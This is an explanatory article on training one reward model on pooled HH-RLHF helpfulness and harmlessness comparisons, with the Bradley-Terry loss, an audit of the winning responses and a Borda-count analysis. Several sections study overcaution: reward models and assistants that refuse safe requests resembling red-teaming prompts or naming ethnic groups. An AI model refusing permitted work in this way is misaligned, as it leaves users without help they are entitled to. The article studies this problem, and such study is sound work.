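# Pooling harmlessness comparisons with helpfulness comparisons in one reward model

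## What are the helpful and harmless comparisons, and how does a reward model learn from them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A person reads a prompt, which may be a single request or a whole conversation so far, and picks one of two possible responses. A reward model, which is a language model that outputs a single number, learns from many thousands of these labeled pairs to give higher scores to the kind of response that people pick. Developers then train the assistant, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

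In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons they collected at the AI company Anthropic. For some pairs, annotators judged which response was more helpful, and for others, which was more harmful. Researchers commonly train one reward model on both kinds of pair. For many pairs this makes no difference, since an abusive or incoherent answer will probably lose under either criterion. But refusing is rarely the more helpful response and often the less harmful one, so a single reward model receives evidence both for and against refusing.

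### From a comparison to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic process into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preference data and train a reward model on it, and optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model. Helpfulness and harmlessness come into conflict in the second step.

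A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Its developers add a small output layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token into one number, the score. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes Anthropic's version of this design, which Bai and colleagues reuse. In that version, the model first trains on pairs built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, typically millions of them, and then on the human comparisons collected for the purpose.

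Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The standard assumption is that the probability of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who studied paired comparisons in the 1950s. If y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost, the Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is

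L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Anthropic's 2021 paper writes the same loss as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). The loss is small when the model scores the winner much higher than the loser, and large when it scores the loser much higher. Training adjusts the network's weights, batch by batch, to reduce the average loss.

If the model scores one response at 1.5 and the other at 0.5, the gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring response is σ(1), or 0.73. If the annotator did prefer that response, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator preferred the other response, to which the model had assigned a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. A label that contradicts the model's ranking always produces a loss larger by exactly the size of the gap than a label that agrees with it, so the loss from a contrary label increases with the model's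 confidence.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if the label is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The strength of each correction is one minus the probability the reward model assigned to that label. At a score gap of 1, a label that agrees with the model's ranking pushes the two scores apart with a force of 0.27, while a reversed label pulls them together with a force of 0.73. A minority of reversed labels can therefore limit a gap that the majority would otherwise keep widening.

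Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, adding 10 to both does not change it. A score of zero therefore has no fixed meaning. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the loss never directly compares responses to different prompts. The gap can be interpreted as a win rate. Bai and colleagues convert a gap of 1 into about 174 points of Elo, the rating system used in chess.

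The loss also doesn't account for why a response was chosen. Its only inputs are the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, so it doesn't distinguish a response chosen for being informative from one chosen for being inoffensive.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this recipe as the standard way to train a reward model, with the Bradley-Terry loss applied to the final token and the outputs at all earlier tokens discarded. The paper proposes a change to the recipe.

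Some of the work on HH-RLHF skips the separate reward model and uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the compared pairs. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, multiplied by a constant. Lowering the loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. Conflicting labels still affect the policy, but directly rather than through a reward model.

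### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

Bai and colleagues built the dataset from live conversations. A crowdworker typed a message to an assistant, saw two candidate replies, chose one, and continued from that reply. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. The workers came mostly from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and a smaller share of the data came from the freelancing site Upwork.

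In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with any text-based task, such as answering a question, editing a document or talking through a plan, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful". In the longer instructions, they added that a good assistant should politely refuse if a user wanted help with something highly inappropriate, so the helpfulness data doesn't reflect compliance alone. They also suggested that their regular workers try requests that only look bad, such as softening an angry email full of curse words, to separate helpfulness from harmlessness more precisely.

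In the harmlessness task, workers red-teamed the assistant, which means they attacked it on purpose to find its failures. They tried to get it to help with harmful goals, such as a bank robbery, or to use toxic language. At each turn they picked the *more harmful* reply, and training then treats the other reply as the preferred one.

That reversal affects what the label means. In the helpfulness task, workers picked the winner as the better reply, even if both replies were poor. In the red-teaming task, they picked the worse reply, and the other became the winner without their endorsing it. That winner can be a thoughtful refusal, a confused non-answer or a slightly milder piece of abuse.

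Each chosen reply also became part of the history for the next turn, so helpful conversations accumulated good replies and tended to improve, while red-teaming conversations accumulated bad ones and tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose this design to explore bad behaviour thoroughly and to let workers fully trick the model. They came to think that it taught good behaviour poorly and that this affected the policies trained on the data. They recommended that others let workers steer towards the better reply instead.

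The researchers gave workers no strict definition of "helpful" or "harmful" and largely let them decide what counted as each. They hoped that variety and the combined judgment of many people would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an outside audit of the data, that workers judging helpfulness were told to weigh quality, completeness and factual accuracy, whereas workers judging harm were told to consider only harm.

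The labels are also noisy. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, and Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons with the weakest preference. They gave the remaining pairs equal weight, so a pair where one recipe is slightly better counts as much as a pair where one reply gives plainly dangerous instructions.

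The helpful and harmless comparisons come from somewhat different groups of people. Around 30 selected workers regularly received high-priority tasks. A second group, drawn from the general pool on Mechanical Turk, worked less regularly and mainly did red teaming. Differences between the helpful and harmless labels may therefore be partly due to differences between annotators, and the dataset gives no easy way to separate the two.

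### How many pairs of each kind

The researchers collected the comparisons in three stages, using a different kind of assistant to write the replies in each. The base data came from a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained to behave as though its prompt always contained exemplary dialogues. The next stage used rejection sampling, in which the model wrote several replies, most often 16, and a reward model trained on the base data selected among them. The online stage used a series of RLHF-trained assistants, which the researchers updated roughly once a week for about five weeks.

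| Stage | Helpful pairs (Bai and colleagues) | Harmless pairs (Bai and colleagues) | Helpful training pairs in the released files | Harmless training pairs in the released files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 44,000 | 42,000 | 43,835 | 42,537 |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 52,421 | no separate file |
| Online | 22,000 | none | 22,007 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 | 118,263 | 42,537 |

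In *CLHA*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) merged all the released files to train an assistant and gave exact counts, which total 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports matching figures of 118,000 helpful and 42,000 harmless pairs. The release contains four subsets, but the 2,000 harmless pairs from rejection sampling do not have a separate one.

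Harmless pairs make up 27% of the data by the original counts and 26.5% by the released training files. The two kinds were close to even in the base stage, and almost all of the imbalance arose later. Rejection sampling added 26 helpful pairs for every harmless one, and the online stage added only helpful pairs. As a result, the reward model's training comparisons of the better assistants' replies were almost all judged for helpfulness. Its harmlessness comparisons come overwhelmingly from the earliest and weakest assistant.

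### What pooling removes

Suppose a user asks how to find out who owns the empty house next door. Response A declines, saying it cannot share private information about people. Response B explains that land ownership is often a public record and that the local registry can search by address. A worker in the helpfulness task would very likely pick B. A cautious worker in the red-teaming task, who is looking for the reply more likely to do harm, might well pick B too, because it could help a stalker or a burglar. The helpfulness pair would then train the reward model to score B above A, and the red-teaming pair would train it to score A above B.

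| Criterion | Question the worker answers | Worker picks | Pair used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Which response is more helpful? | B | B wins, A loses |
| Harmlessness | Which response is more harmful? | B | A wins, B loses |

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) compares reward models trained on only the helpful or only the harmless split with models trained on both. In the paper's example, a mild request concerning an email, the harmless model scored the refusal higher, treating the request as an invasion of privacy. The helpful model and the model trained on both splits scored the informative answer higher, though the model trained on both gave it a lower score than the helpful model did. Because the loss constrains only the differences between scores, that lower score alone is weak evidence of a conflict, and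 the opposite rankings from the helpful and harmless models are clearer evidence.

Pooling means training one reward model on pairs from both splits with no marker to show which criterion produced each label. On the released files, the pooled loss is an average over 160,800 pairs:

L_pooled = 0.735 × (average loss on helpful pairs) + 0.265 × (average loss on harmless pairs).

Both terms contain the same function r. In the example of the empty house, raising B's score relative to A's lowers the loss on a helpful pair and raises it on a harmless pair. A model that received the criterion as input could satisfy both by ranking the responses differently for each criterion. The pooled reward model doesn't receive it, so it has to give each response a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning*, a 2023 paper, uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a label but is missing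 from the model's input, and the criterion in pooled HH-RLHF is an example.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) kept the conflict visible by having annotators rank the same two responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and it trained a separate model on each set of labels. Its illustration includes a pair with opposite rankings. In HH-RLHF, each comparison was made under only one criterion, so nobody can directly count how many pairs would have a different winner under the other. The conflict in that data is mostly between similar pairs rather than within a single pair.

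Pooling discards the marker of which criterion each comparison was judged by, but the text still contains clues. Most red-teaming prompts are plainly attempts to provoke harm. Experiments in *Distributional Preference Learning* found that models trained on the combined data could distinguish the two types of prompt, and scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to innocent ones by helpfulness. Subject matter is another clue. Chehbouni and colleagues ran topic modelling on both splits and found cooking, history and holidays in the helpful one, and digital piracy, relationships and alcohol in the harmless one. The only topic common to both was generic conversation between a person and an assistant. Earlier turns can also help, since increasingly bad replies suggest red teaming.

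A reward model that picks up these clues can follow both criteria over much of the data. It should have the most difficulty with requests that could have come from either task. These requests, like the one about the empty house, are harmless in themselves but contain a word or subject that resembles red teaming.

Averages over the whole pool can hide this. *SEAL* (2024) audited the features of responses in the 160,800 training pairs and found refusals in 4.8% of the winners and 4.8% of the losers, so the pooled labels show no overall preference for or against refusing. Refusals could still do well in one split and badly in the other, or there could be no strong pattern in either. Winners were more often helpful than losers (78% against 70%) and more often harmless (94% against 90%), which is consistent with the two criteria agreeing on much of the data.

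### How researchers test for the conflict, and who still uses the data

The simplest measure of a reward model is its accuracy on pairs kept out of training, which is how often it gives the winner the higher score. For a pooled model, a single accuracy figure depends on the test set's mix of helpful and harmless pairs, so separate figures for the two kinds are more informative.

RewardBench is a public benchmark that applies the same idea to new prompts. Each item has a better and a worse response, and the reward model is correct if it scores the better one higher. The benchmark covers conversation, reasoning and safety. The better response is a refusal in some safety subsets and an answer in others, so a model cannot do well on all of them simply by favouring refusals.

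Several of those items come from XSTest, a test set that pairs safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), with unsafe prompts. Tanwar and Atanasova list 250 RewardBench items from XSTest in which the model should prefer an answer and 154 in which it should prefer a refusal. Researchers also give XSTest prompts directly to assistants to measure over-refusal, which means declining safe requests. This tests the policy rather than the reward model, and the results can differ. A reward model can rank a refusal too highly without the policy learning to refuse, if the policy seldom produces a refusal for training to reinforce.

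Researchers have kept using HH-RLHF, although it is old for the field and its responses came from models much weaker than current ones. In 2024 Chehbouni and colleagues counted over 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. By October 2026, according to Tanwar and Atanasova, the dataset had over 28,000 downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and developers had used it to train more than 501 publicly available reward models.

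These users do not all train on the same mixture. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) combines 34,873 helpful pairs with 35,908 harmless ones after removing long examples, so harmless pairs make up 51% of its training data. They made up 26.5% when Fang and colleagues merged every released file. Judging by these counts, the 2026 paper probably drew its helpful pairs from the base stage alone. Two reward models reported as trained on HH-RLHF can therefore differ by a factor of nearly two in their share of harmless comparisons.

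## What do the harmless labels reward?

How the harmless pairs affect a reward model depends on which responses were preferred. Chehbouni and colleagues read the preferred responses and found that few were refusals, contrary to the usual summary of these pairs.

### What the winning responses contain

Chehbouni and colleagues audited the harmless split by first reading 400 conversations and grouping the winning responses into three categories. They then drew a random tenth of the split, about 4,200 conversations, and labelled each one by hand. They accepted the crowdworkers' own interpretations of "harm" and judged each winning response without comparing it to the rejected one.

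| Category | What the winning response does | Share of winners |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful and offers advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Fails to perform: produces nonsense, misunderstands, repeats the question or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

If the sample is representative, about 5,000 of the 42,537 harmless training pairs have an acceptable winner. In one of them, a user calls old people dirty and a burden on society, and the assistant objects that this is unfair and offers to talk about why the user is upset. A pair like this trains a reward model to score a considerate objection above the worse reply.

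Over thousands of comparisons, unhelpful winners can instead teach the reward model that confusion, or a request to rephrase, is a sign of a good response. One user asked for a list of perverse words, and the winning reply had a garbled placeholder where a word should have been. A crowdworker could sensibly prefer that to a list of obscenities, but the label records only that the garbled text won.

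When a harmful reply wins a comparison, it is the less bad of two bad replies. In one conversation, a user who claims to be a detective wants to pin a murder on a homeless man in custody. In the winning reply, the assistant asks whether the user has any homeless friends to choose from instead. In the losing reply, it suggests accusing the man of a second killing. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice" because the crowdworker had no harmless option to pick.

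A relative label cannot mark a response as acceptable, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the assistant never wrote a refusal, the loss does not include one. The reward model may still score a refusal above both replies, but only by generalising from other pairs. Marking acceptability requires judging each response separately. Annotators for BeaverTails, a later dataset that Chehbouni and colleagues used for comparison, did this by checking each answer against 14 categories of harm before ranking pairs of answers.

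Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", an assistant that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They noticed that the data had almost no examples of this after the first turn, because red-teaming conversations continued from the worse reply, so a flat "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score well.

### Do refusals win when they appear?

The audit's 11.8% is not enough to tell whether refusals are usually preferred. Refusals could be rare in the data and still be preferred almost every time the assistant produced one. We would also need the share of refusals among the rejected responses, which Chehbouni and colleagues did not report. *SEAL* reports both shares only for the two splits combined, where they are equal.

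Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *What's in My Human Feedback?* They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that here breaks down the difference between two responses into a few features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 percentage points. So refusals tend to beat compliance with a plainly harmful request, though by a moderate margin. This feature appeared in 9% of the data, which is at most about a third of the harmless split.

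Movva and colleagues also found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting, instead of answering directly, lowered a response's win rate by 14 points. They report one result for all of HH-RLHF, so it probably reflects mainly the helpful pairs, which are far more numerous. Confused or evasive replies tend to lose in the data as a whole, but they make up a large share of the winners in the harmless split.

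The helpful labels also favour longer responses on average, while the harmless labels favour shorter ones. Chehbouni and colleagues report average lengths in tokens (words or pieces of words) for the full dataset and the helpful split, and the harmless averages here are worked out from those by subtraction. Helpful winners average 85 tokens and helpful losers 77. Harmless winners average about 39 and harmless losers about 50. Training on the pooled data could therefore teach a reward model to favour longer responses to helpful prompts and shorter ones to red-teaming prompts, whether or not the short response is a refusal.

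### How reliable are the counts and the labels?

With 4,200 conversations, sampling error in the audit is only about one percentage point. The labellers' judgement is a larger source of error, because only one person, an author of the paper, labelled each conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the category totals stayed close, but agreement on individual conversations was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). For example, one labeller found a lukewarm comment on the Black Lives Matter movement harmful and another found it acceptable. The overall shares are therefore more reliable than any single label.

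The "acceptable" category is also strict. It requires a refusal or an explanation of the harm, so a normal, useful answer to an innocent question doesn't clearly fit any category, and the harmless split contains innocent questions. Responses can meet the standard, though. Chehbouni and colleagues applied the same categories to the 58 harmlessness items in a small evaluation set that Anthropic's researchers built, and rated 62% of them acceptable.

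GPT-4-turbo, which labelled the whole pool for *SEAL*, classed only about 6% of winners as not harmless. If 43.7% of winners in the harmlessness comparisons are harmful, the figure for the whole pool should be at least 11.6%. But GPT-4-turbo judged only whether the last response was harmless to the human in the conversation, so an insult aimed at a third party might pass its test and fail the audit's.

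The crowdworkers' own labels are uncertain too. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers comes from about 320 test pairs, which Bai and colleagues suspected were unusually difficult. The figure also isn't specific to harmlessness, because the test data mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement of 76% for an earlier summarisation dataset and 73% for one of general instructions, although the three studies did not measure agreement in the same way.

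Shen and colleagues tested for label noise without collecting new labels. They reversed a growing share of the labels in four preference datasets and measured how this affected the confidence of reward models' predictions. On HH-RLHF and one other dataset, the predicted probabilities fell towards 0.5 with fewer labels reversed than on the remaining two, which suggests that the original labels were already noisier. They also found that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are often much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated labels. *SEAL* likewise reports that in 73% of pairs, GPT-4-turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness gave no reason to prefer either response. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from near-ties, which even a careful annotator could decide either way.

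In early versions of the task, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful behaviour but choose the least harmful reply, which confused some of them and led to mistakes.

### The two splits also ask about different things

Chehbouni and colleagues compared the most distinctive words in each split. Food words such as "oregano" and "squash" stand out in the helpful split, and slurs and crime vocabulary in the harmless one. They also grouped the red-teaming prompts into ten clusters:

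- racist language
- offensive language
- sexual content
- violence
- drugs
- theft
- other illegal activities
- privacy
- harmful pranks
- irrelevant

The last cluster contains prompts that are unlikely to provoke harm. One crowdworker asked what noises dinosaurs made, and another asked whether time only flows forward. Elsewhere in the split, someone asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. Crowdworkers compared replies to these questions under the same instruction as replies to questions about rape and robbery.

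The splits also mention different groups of people. Chehbouni and colleagues counted how often 50 identity terms appeared and found that "old", "young" and "American" were more common in helpful prompts, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in harmless ones. The red-teaming prompts include many racist questions, so these words often appear there alongside hostile language.

A pooled reward model can use such words to infer the missing criterion. After "oregano", it can score responses by how informative they are, and after a slur, it can score them by how little harm they do. But the training loss doesn't distinguish between a model that has recognised hostile intent and one that has learned to rely on a word that often accompanies it. If "Muslim" appears mostly in red-teaming prompts, a reward model may apply the harmlessness standard to a question about Muslim holidays.

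The audit's training experiments, which used DPO rather than a separate reward model, are consistent with this, since the trained assistants refused safe questions about some groups much more often than about others. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a related pattern in ten open reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. The models gave systematically low scores to references to groups such as Black people and Jews, possibly as an unintended effect of harmlessness training. This is weaker evidence about HH-RLHF because the ten models were not chosen for having trained on it, and because Movva and colleagues question whether results from such an artificial prompt extend to ordinary use.

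### Is the trade-off inherent or a product of the data?

Researchers often speak of a single conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but the data contains three separate problems.

The first is real disagreement about the same response, as with the question about the empty house next door. Both labels can be correct, and better annotators would not remove the disagreement.

Random labelling mistakes weaken the preference a reward model learns but don't reverse it. Suppose annotators prefer one response 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, the preference falls to 74% and the gap to about 1.0, but the same response still scores higher. Unhelpful responses that win harmlessness comparisons do more damage because they consistently push the model towards replies that the helpfulness labels tend to penalise. Little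 of this disagreement comes from a conflict of values. A clear and polite refusal would probably have won under either criterion if the assistant had offered one instead of the garbled placeholder.

Finally, the two sets of comparisons use different prompts. Answering a cooking question and refusing to help with a robbery are compatible, and one reward model can learn to reward both. Problems arise only when a misleading cue determines which standard the model applies.

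As evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on one do worse than chance on the other. Some of that is surely real disagreement between the two criteria. But a reward model trained for helpfulness would also score a garbled response below a fluent one, and if the garbled response had been labeled more harmless, the test would count that as a conflict too.

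Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have been too quick to treat the trade-off as inevitable. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite Bai and colleagues and found that half mention a trade-off. They say researchers tend to present it as a necessary result of making models safe, rather than as a result of oversimplified objectives or low-quality data. When an assistant refuses a safe question because it names an ethnic group, the assistant becomes less helpful without making anyone safer. Chehbouni and colleagues also blame the practice of leaving ethical considerations until the last stage of development, after a model has learned from internet text.

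Their evidence supports this for much of the harmless split, since so many of the winning responses are failures of the assistant that wrote them. Some conflict remains, and they concede that the two principles can contradict each other. Someone who wants instructions for killing a person will find the instructions more helpful than a refusal, however good the data is. A "hostage negotiator" would make the refusal more useful by explaining the objection and offering to help with whatever lies behind the request, but would still withhold what the user asked for.

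## What score should a single model give when the criterion is hidden?

Even with perfect annotation, the two criteria would sometimes favour different responses, and a pooled reward model would still have to give each response a single score. In theory, this score reflects how often the response wins comparisons rather than how good it is on average across the two criteria. A response that is good on average can therefore still get a low score if it doesn't win often.

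### Training ranks responses by their average win rate

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell set out the theory in *Distributional Preference Learning*. For a given prompt, each possible response a has a utility u(a, z), a number for how good it is, which depends on the hidden context z. In pooled HH-RLHF, z is the criterion, so each response has one utility for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An annotator prefers whichever response has the higher utility under the criterion for that comparison.

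The reward model never receives z. All it can learn about two responses is how often one beats the other across the whole pool. If a share h of the labels comes from the helpfulness task, that probability is

p(a, b) = h × H(a, b) + (1 − h) × S(a, b),

where H(a, b) is 1 if a is the more helpful response and 0 if b is, and S(a, b) does the same for harmlessness. A tie counts as ½.

The Borda count of a response is the average of p(a, b) over the alternatives b. By the theorem, Bradley-Terry training scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any response any score without affecting the other scores.

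The reason lies in how the corrections from individual labels add up. Every comparison that a wins pushes its score up, and every comparison it loses pushes the score down, more strongly the more the outcome contradicts the model. Training settles where these pushes cancel, which happens when

average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of p(a, b).

The left side is the win rate the model predicts for a, and the right side is the Borda count. If we also compare each response with itself and count that as a tie, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

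The result is older than language models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry. It also gives a version that doesn't assume uniform sampling, in which each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears as a candidate.

Using DPO, which skips the reward model, doesn't avoid the issue. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that, with enough data, the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

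### An example with a safe partial answer

Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. One response complies in full and explains the reactions in detail. Another gives a safe partial answer that names only the combinations to avoid. A third refuses. Helpfulness labels rank them in that order, and harmlessness labels rank them in reverse. Suppose also that 73% of the labels are for helpfulness, as in the original HH-RLHF counts, and that each response has a utility between 0 and 1 under each criterion.

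| Response | Helpful utility | Harmless utility | Expected utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Partial answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Refuse | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The expected utility is the average of the two utilities, weighted by 0.73 and 0.27. For the Borda count, complying beats both alternatives in 73% of labels. The partial answer beats refusing in 73% of labels but beats complying in only 27%, which averages to 0.50. (The definition in *Distributional Preference Learning* includes the tie with itself, which changes the three counts to 0.65, 0.50 and 0.35 and leaves the order alone.)

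The partial answer has the highest expected utility because it is nearly as helpful as complying and nearly as safe as refusing, but the trained model scores complying higher. No mix of data makes the partial answer the sole top scorer. If h is the share of comparisons that are about helpfulness, complying has a Borda count of h, refusing has 1 − h, and the partial answer always has 0.50. Complying scores highest when h is above 0.5, refusing scores highest when it is below, and all three tie at exactly 0.5. A developer who adds harmless pairs until the model stops favouring full compliance will get a model that favours refusal.

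Solving the equation above for this example gives scores of about 0.68 for complying, 0 for the partial answer and −0.68 for refusing. The model predicts that complying beats refusing 80% of the time and beats the partial answer 66% of the time, but the true figure is 73% for both. No set of three scores can produce 73% for all three pairs, so the model's probabilities are wrong even with unlimited data.

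*Distributional Preference Learning* also shows that a response's Borda count equals its average percentile rank, meaning the share of alternatives it beats under each criterion, averaged over the criteria. The scores therefore don't reflect how much better or worse one response is than another. The partial answer ranks in the middle under both criteria, and it gets no credit for being nearly as good as the top response under each. Losing a harmlessness comparison counts the same whether the reply is catastrophically harmful or slightly rude. This protects the ranking from annotators with extreme views, but it also prevents a few labels about very serious harm from outweighing many labels about small gains in helpfulness.

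The outcome depends heavily on how the harmlessness labels treat the partial answer. If workers in the red-teaming task judged it at least as safe as a refusal and preferred it, the harmlessness order would become partial answer first, then refusal, then compliance. The partial answer would then have the highest Borda count whenever the helpful share was below two thirds. At a helpful share of 0.73, it would still score lower than compliance, 0.64 to 0.73, if all three responses appeared equally often.

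The ranking now also depends on how often each response appears. With the new order and a helpful share of 0.73, the partial answer scores higher than complying once refusals make up more than 46% of the candidates, because it beats refusals under both criteria and complying doesn't. The ranking changes with the set of responses workers see, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Shirali and colleagues stress that this dependence persists with infinite data. In one of their examples, raising one response's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

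Borda count does not always penalise compromises. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally common types of reader: one strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility but the highest Borda count. Halpern and colleagues note that critics usually fault Borda count for favouring bland options that nobody much dislikes. In the summary example, a third group of readers ranks the compromise first, which cannot happen when there are only two criteria and they rank the options in exactly opposite order.

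### Why the average utility cannot be recovered

A better training loss cannot fix this in general. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that no method that uses only comparisons, even unlimited numbers of them, can always rank responses by expected utility. The proof constructs two situations that produce identical data but have opposite correct rankings.

The chemicals example shows the same thing. If the partial answer's utilities were 0.2 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.9, it would be a poor and fairly risky answer, but it would still come second under both criteria, so every label would stay the same. Its expected utility, however, would fall from 0.83 to 0.17, making it the worst of the three responses instead of the best. A training method that receives only the labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

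This argument assumes that annotators always choose the response they consider better. Real annotators are noisy, and their noise could in principle reveal how strongly they feel, because people make more mistakes on close calls. But Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem remains for any continuous model of noisy choice when the data doesn't show which type of annotator gave each label. Without that information, an even split could mean that all the annotators are indifferent, or that half strongly prefer one response and half the other.

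The loss can be large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it as the ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility of the response the method selects. Their bounds depend on β, which sets how reliably annotators choose the response they consider better. If utilities range from 0 to 1 and β = 5, an annotator picks the better response 99% of the time when the two responses' utilities differ by 1. Then any method that sees one comparison per person can lose a factor of about 2.5 in the worst case. For Borda count, the worst-case factor is between 2.5 and 6.4. The bounds apply to disagreement between criteria if we treat each criterion as a type of person, but they come from constructed worst cases and don't estimate the loss on HH-RLHF.

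*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that a single model learns to rank responses by expected utility if the hidden context shifts each response's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution. Ordinary carelessness might roughly meet this condition, but the choice of criterion does not. Switching from helpfulness to harmlessness lowers the utility of complying and raises the utility of refusing, so the shifts are not independent.

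### The reward model as an implicit classifier of prompts

So far the helpful share has been the same for every prompt, but in HH-RLHF it varies. Almost all questions about recipes come from the helpfulness task, and almost all requests for help with a robbery come from red teaming. Let h(x) be the share of helpfulness labels among the training prompts that the model treats like x.

Consider an idealised case with only two responses, complying and refusing. Every helpfulness label prefers complying, and every harmlessness label prefers refusing. For prompts like x, complying therefore wins with probability h(x). The Bradley-Terry model matches this probability when σ(gap) = h(x), where the gap is the score for complying minus the score for refusing. Solving for the gap gives

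r(x, comply) − r(x, refuse) = ln( h(x) / (1 − h(x)) ).

| Prompt | h(x) | Gap | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request for help | 0.90 | 2.20 | Comply |
| Prompt with no clues about its source | 0.73 | 0.99 | Comply |
| Safe request that resembles red teaming | 0.40 | −0.41 | Refuse |
| Plain request for help with a crime | 0.05 | −2.94 | Refuse |

The gap in the formula depends only on how likely it is that a prompt like this came from the helpfulness task, not on whether the request is dangerous. For example, a worker in either task would presumably see nothing wrong with explaining how to kill a Python process. But if 60% of the training prompts that the model groups with this question are red-teaming prompts about killing, h(x) is 0.4 and the refusal gets the higher score because of labels collected on other requests.

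The question about the empty house next door could have the same gap for a different reason, because the two criteria may really disagree about the answer. A score of −0.41 alone doesn't show whether it comes from a real conflict between the criteria or from the model misclassifying the prompt.

A modest negative gap, which favors refusing, can still have a large effect on the policy. Policy training usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In the ideal solution that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies the odds of complying by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. A gap of −0.41 reduces the odds by a third if λ is 1, and by a factor of nearly 60 if λ is 0.1. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001, a penalty so weak that they thought it might be unnecessary. Actual training stops far short of the ideal solution, so the formula exaggerates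 the effect.

The overall mix of data also enters the formula. By Bayes' rule, the gap splits into two parts:

gap = ln(0.73 / 0.27) + ln( how common prompts like x are in the helpful split / how common they are in the harmless split ).

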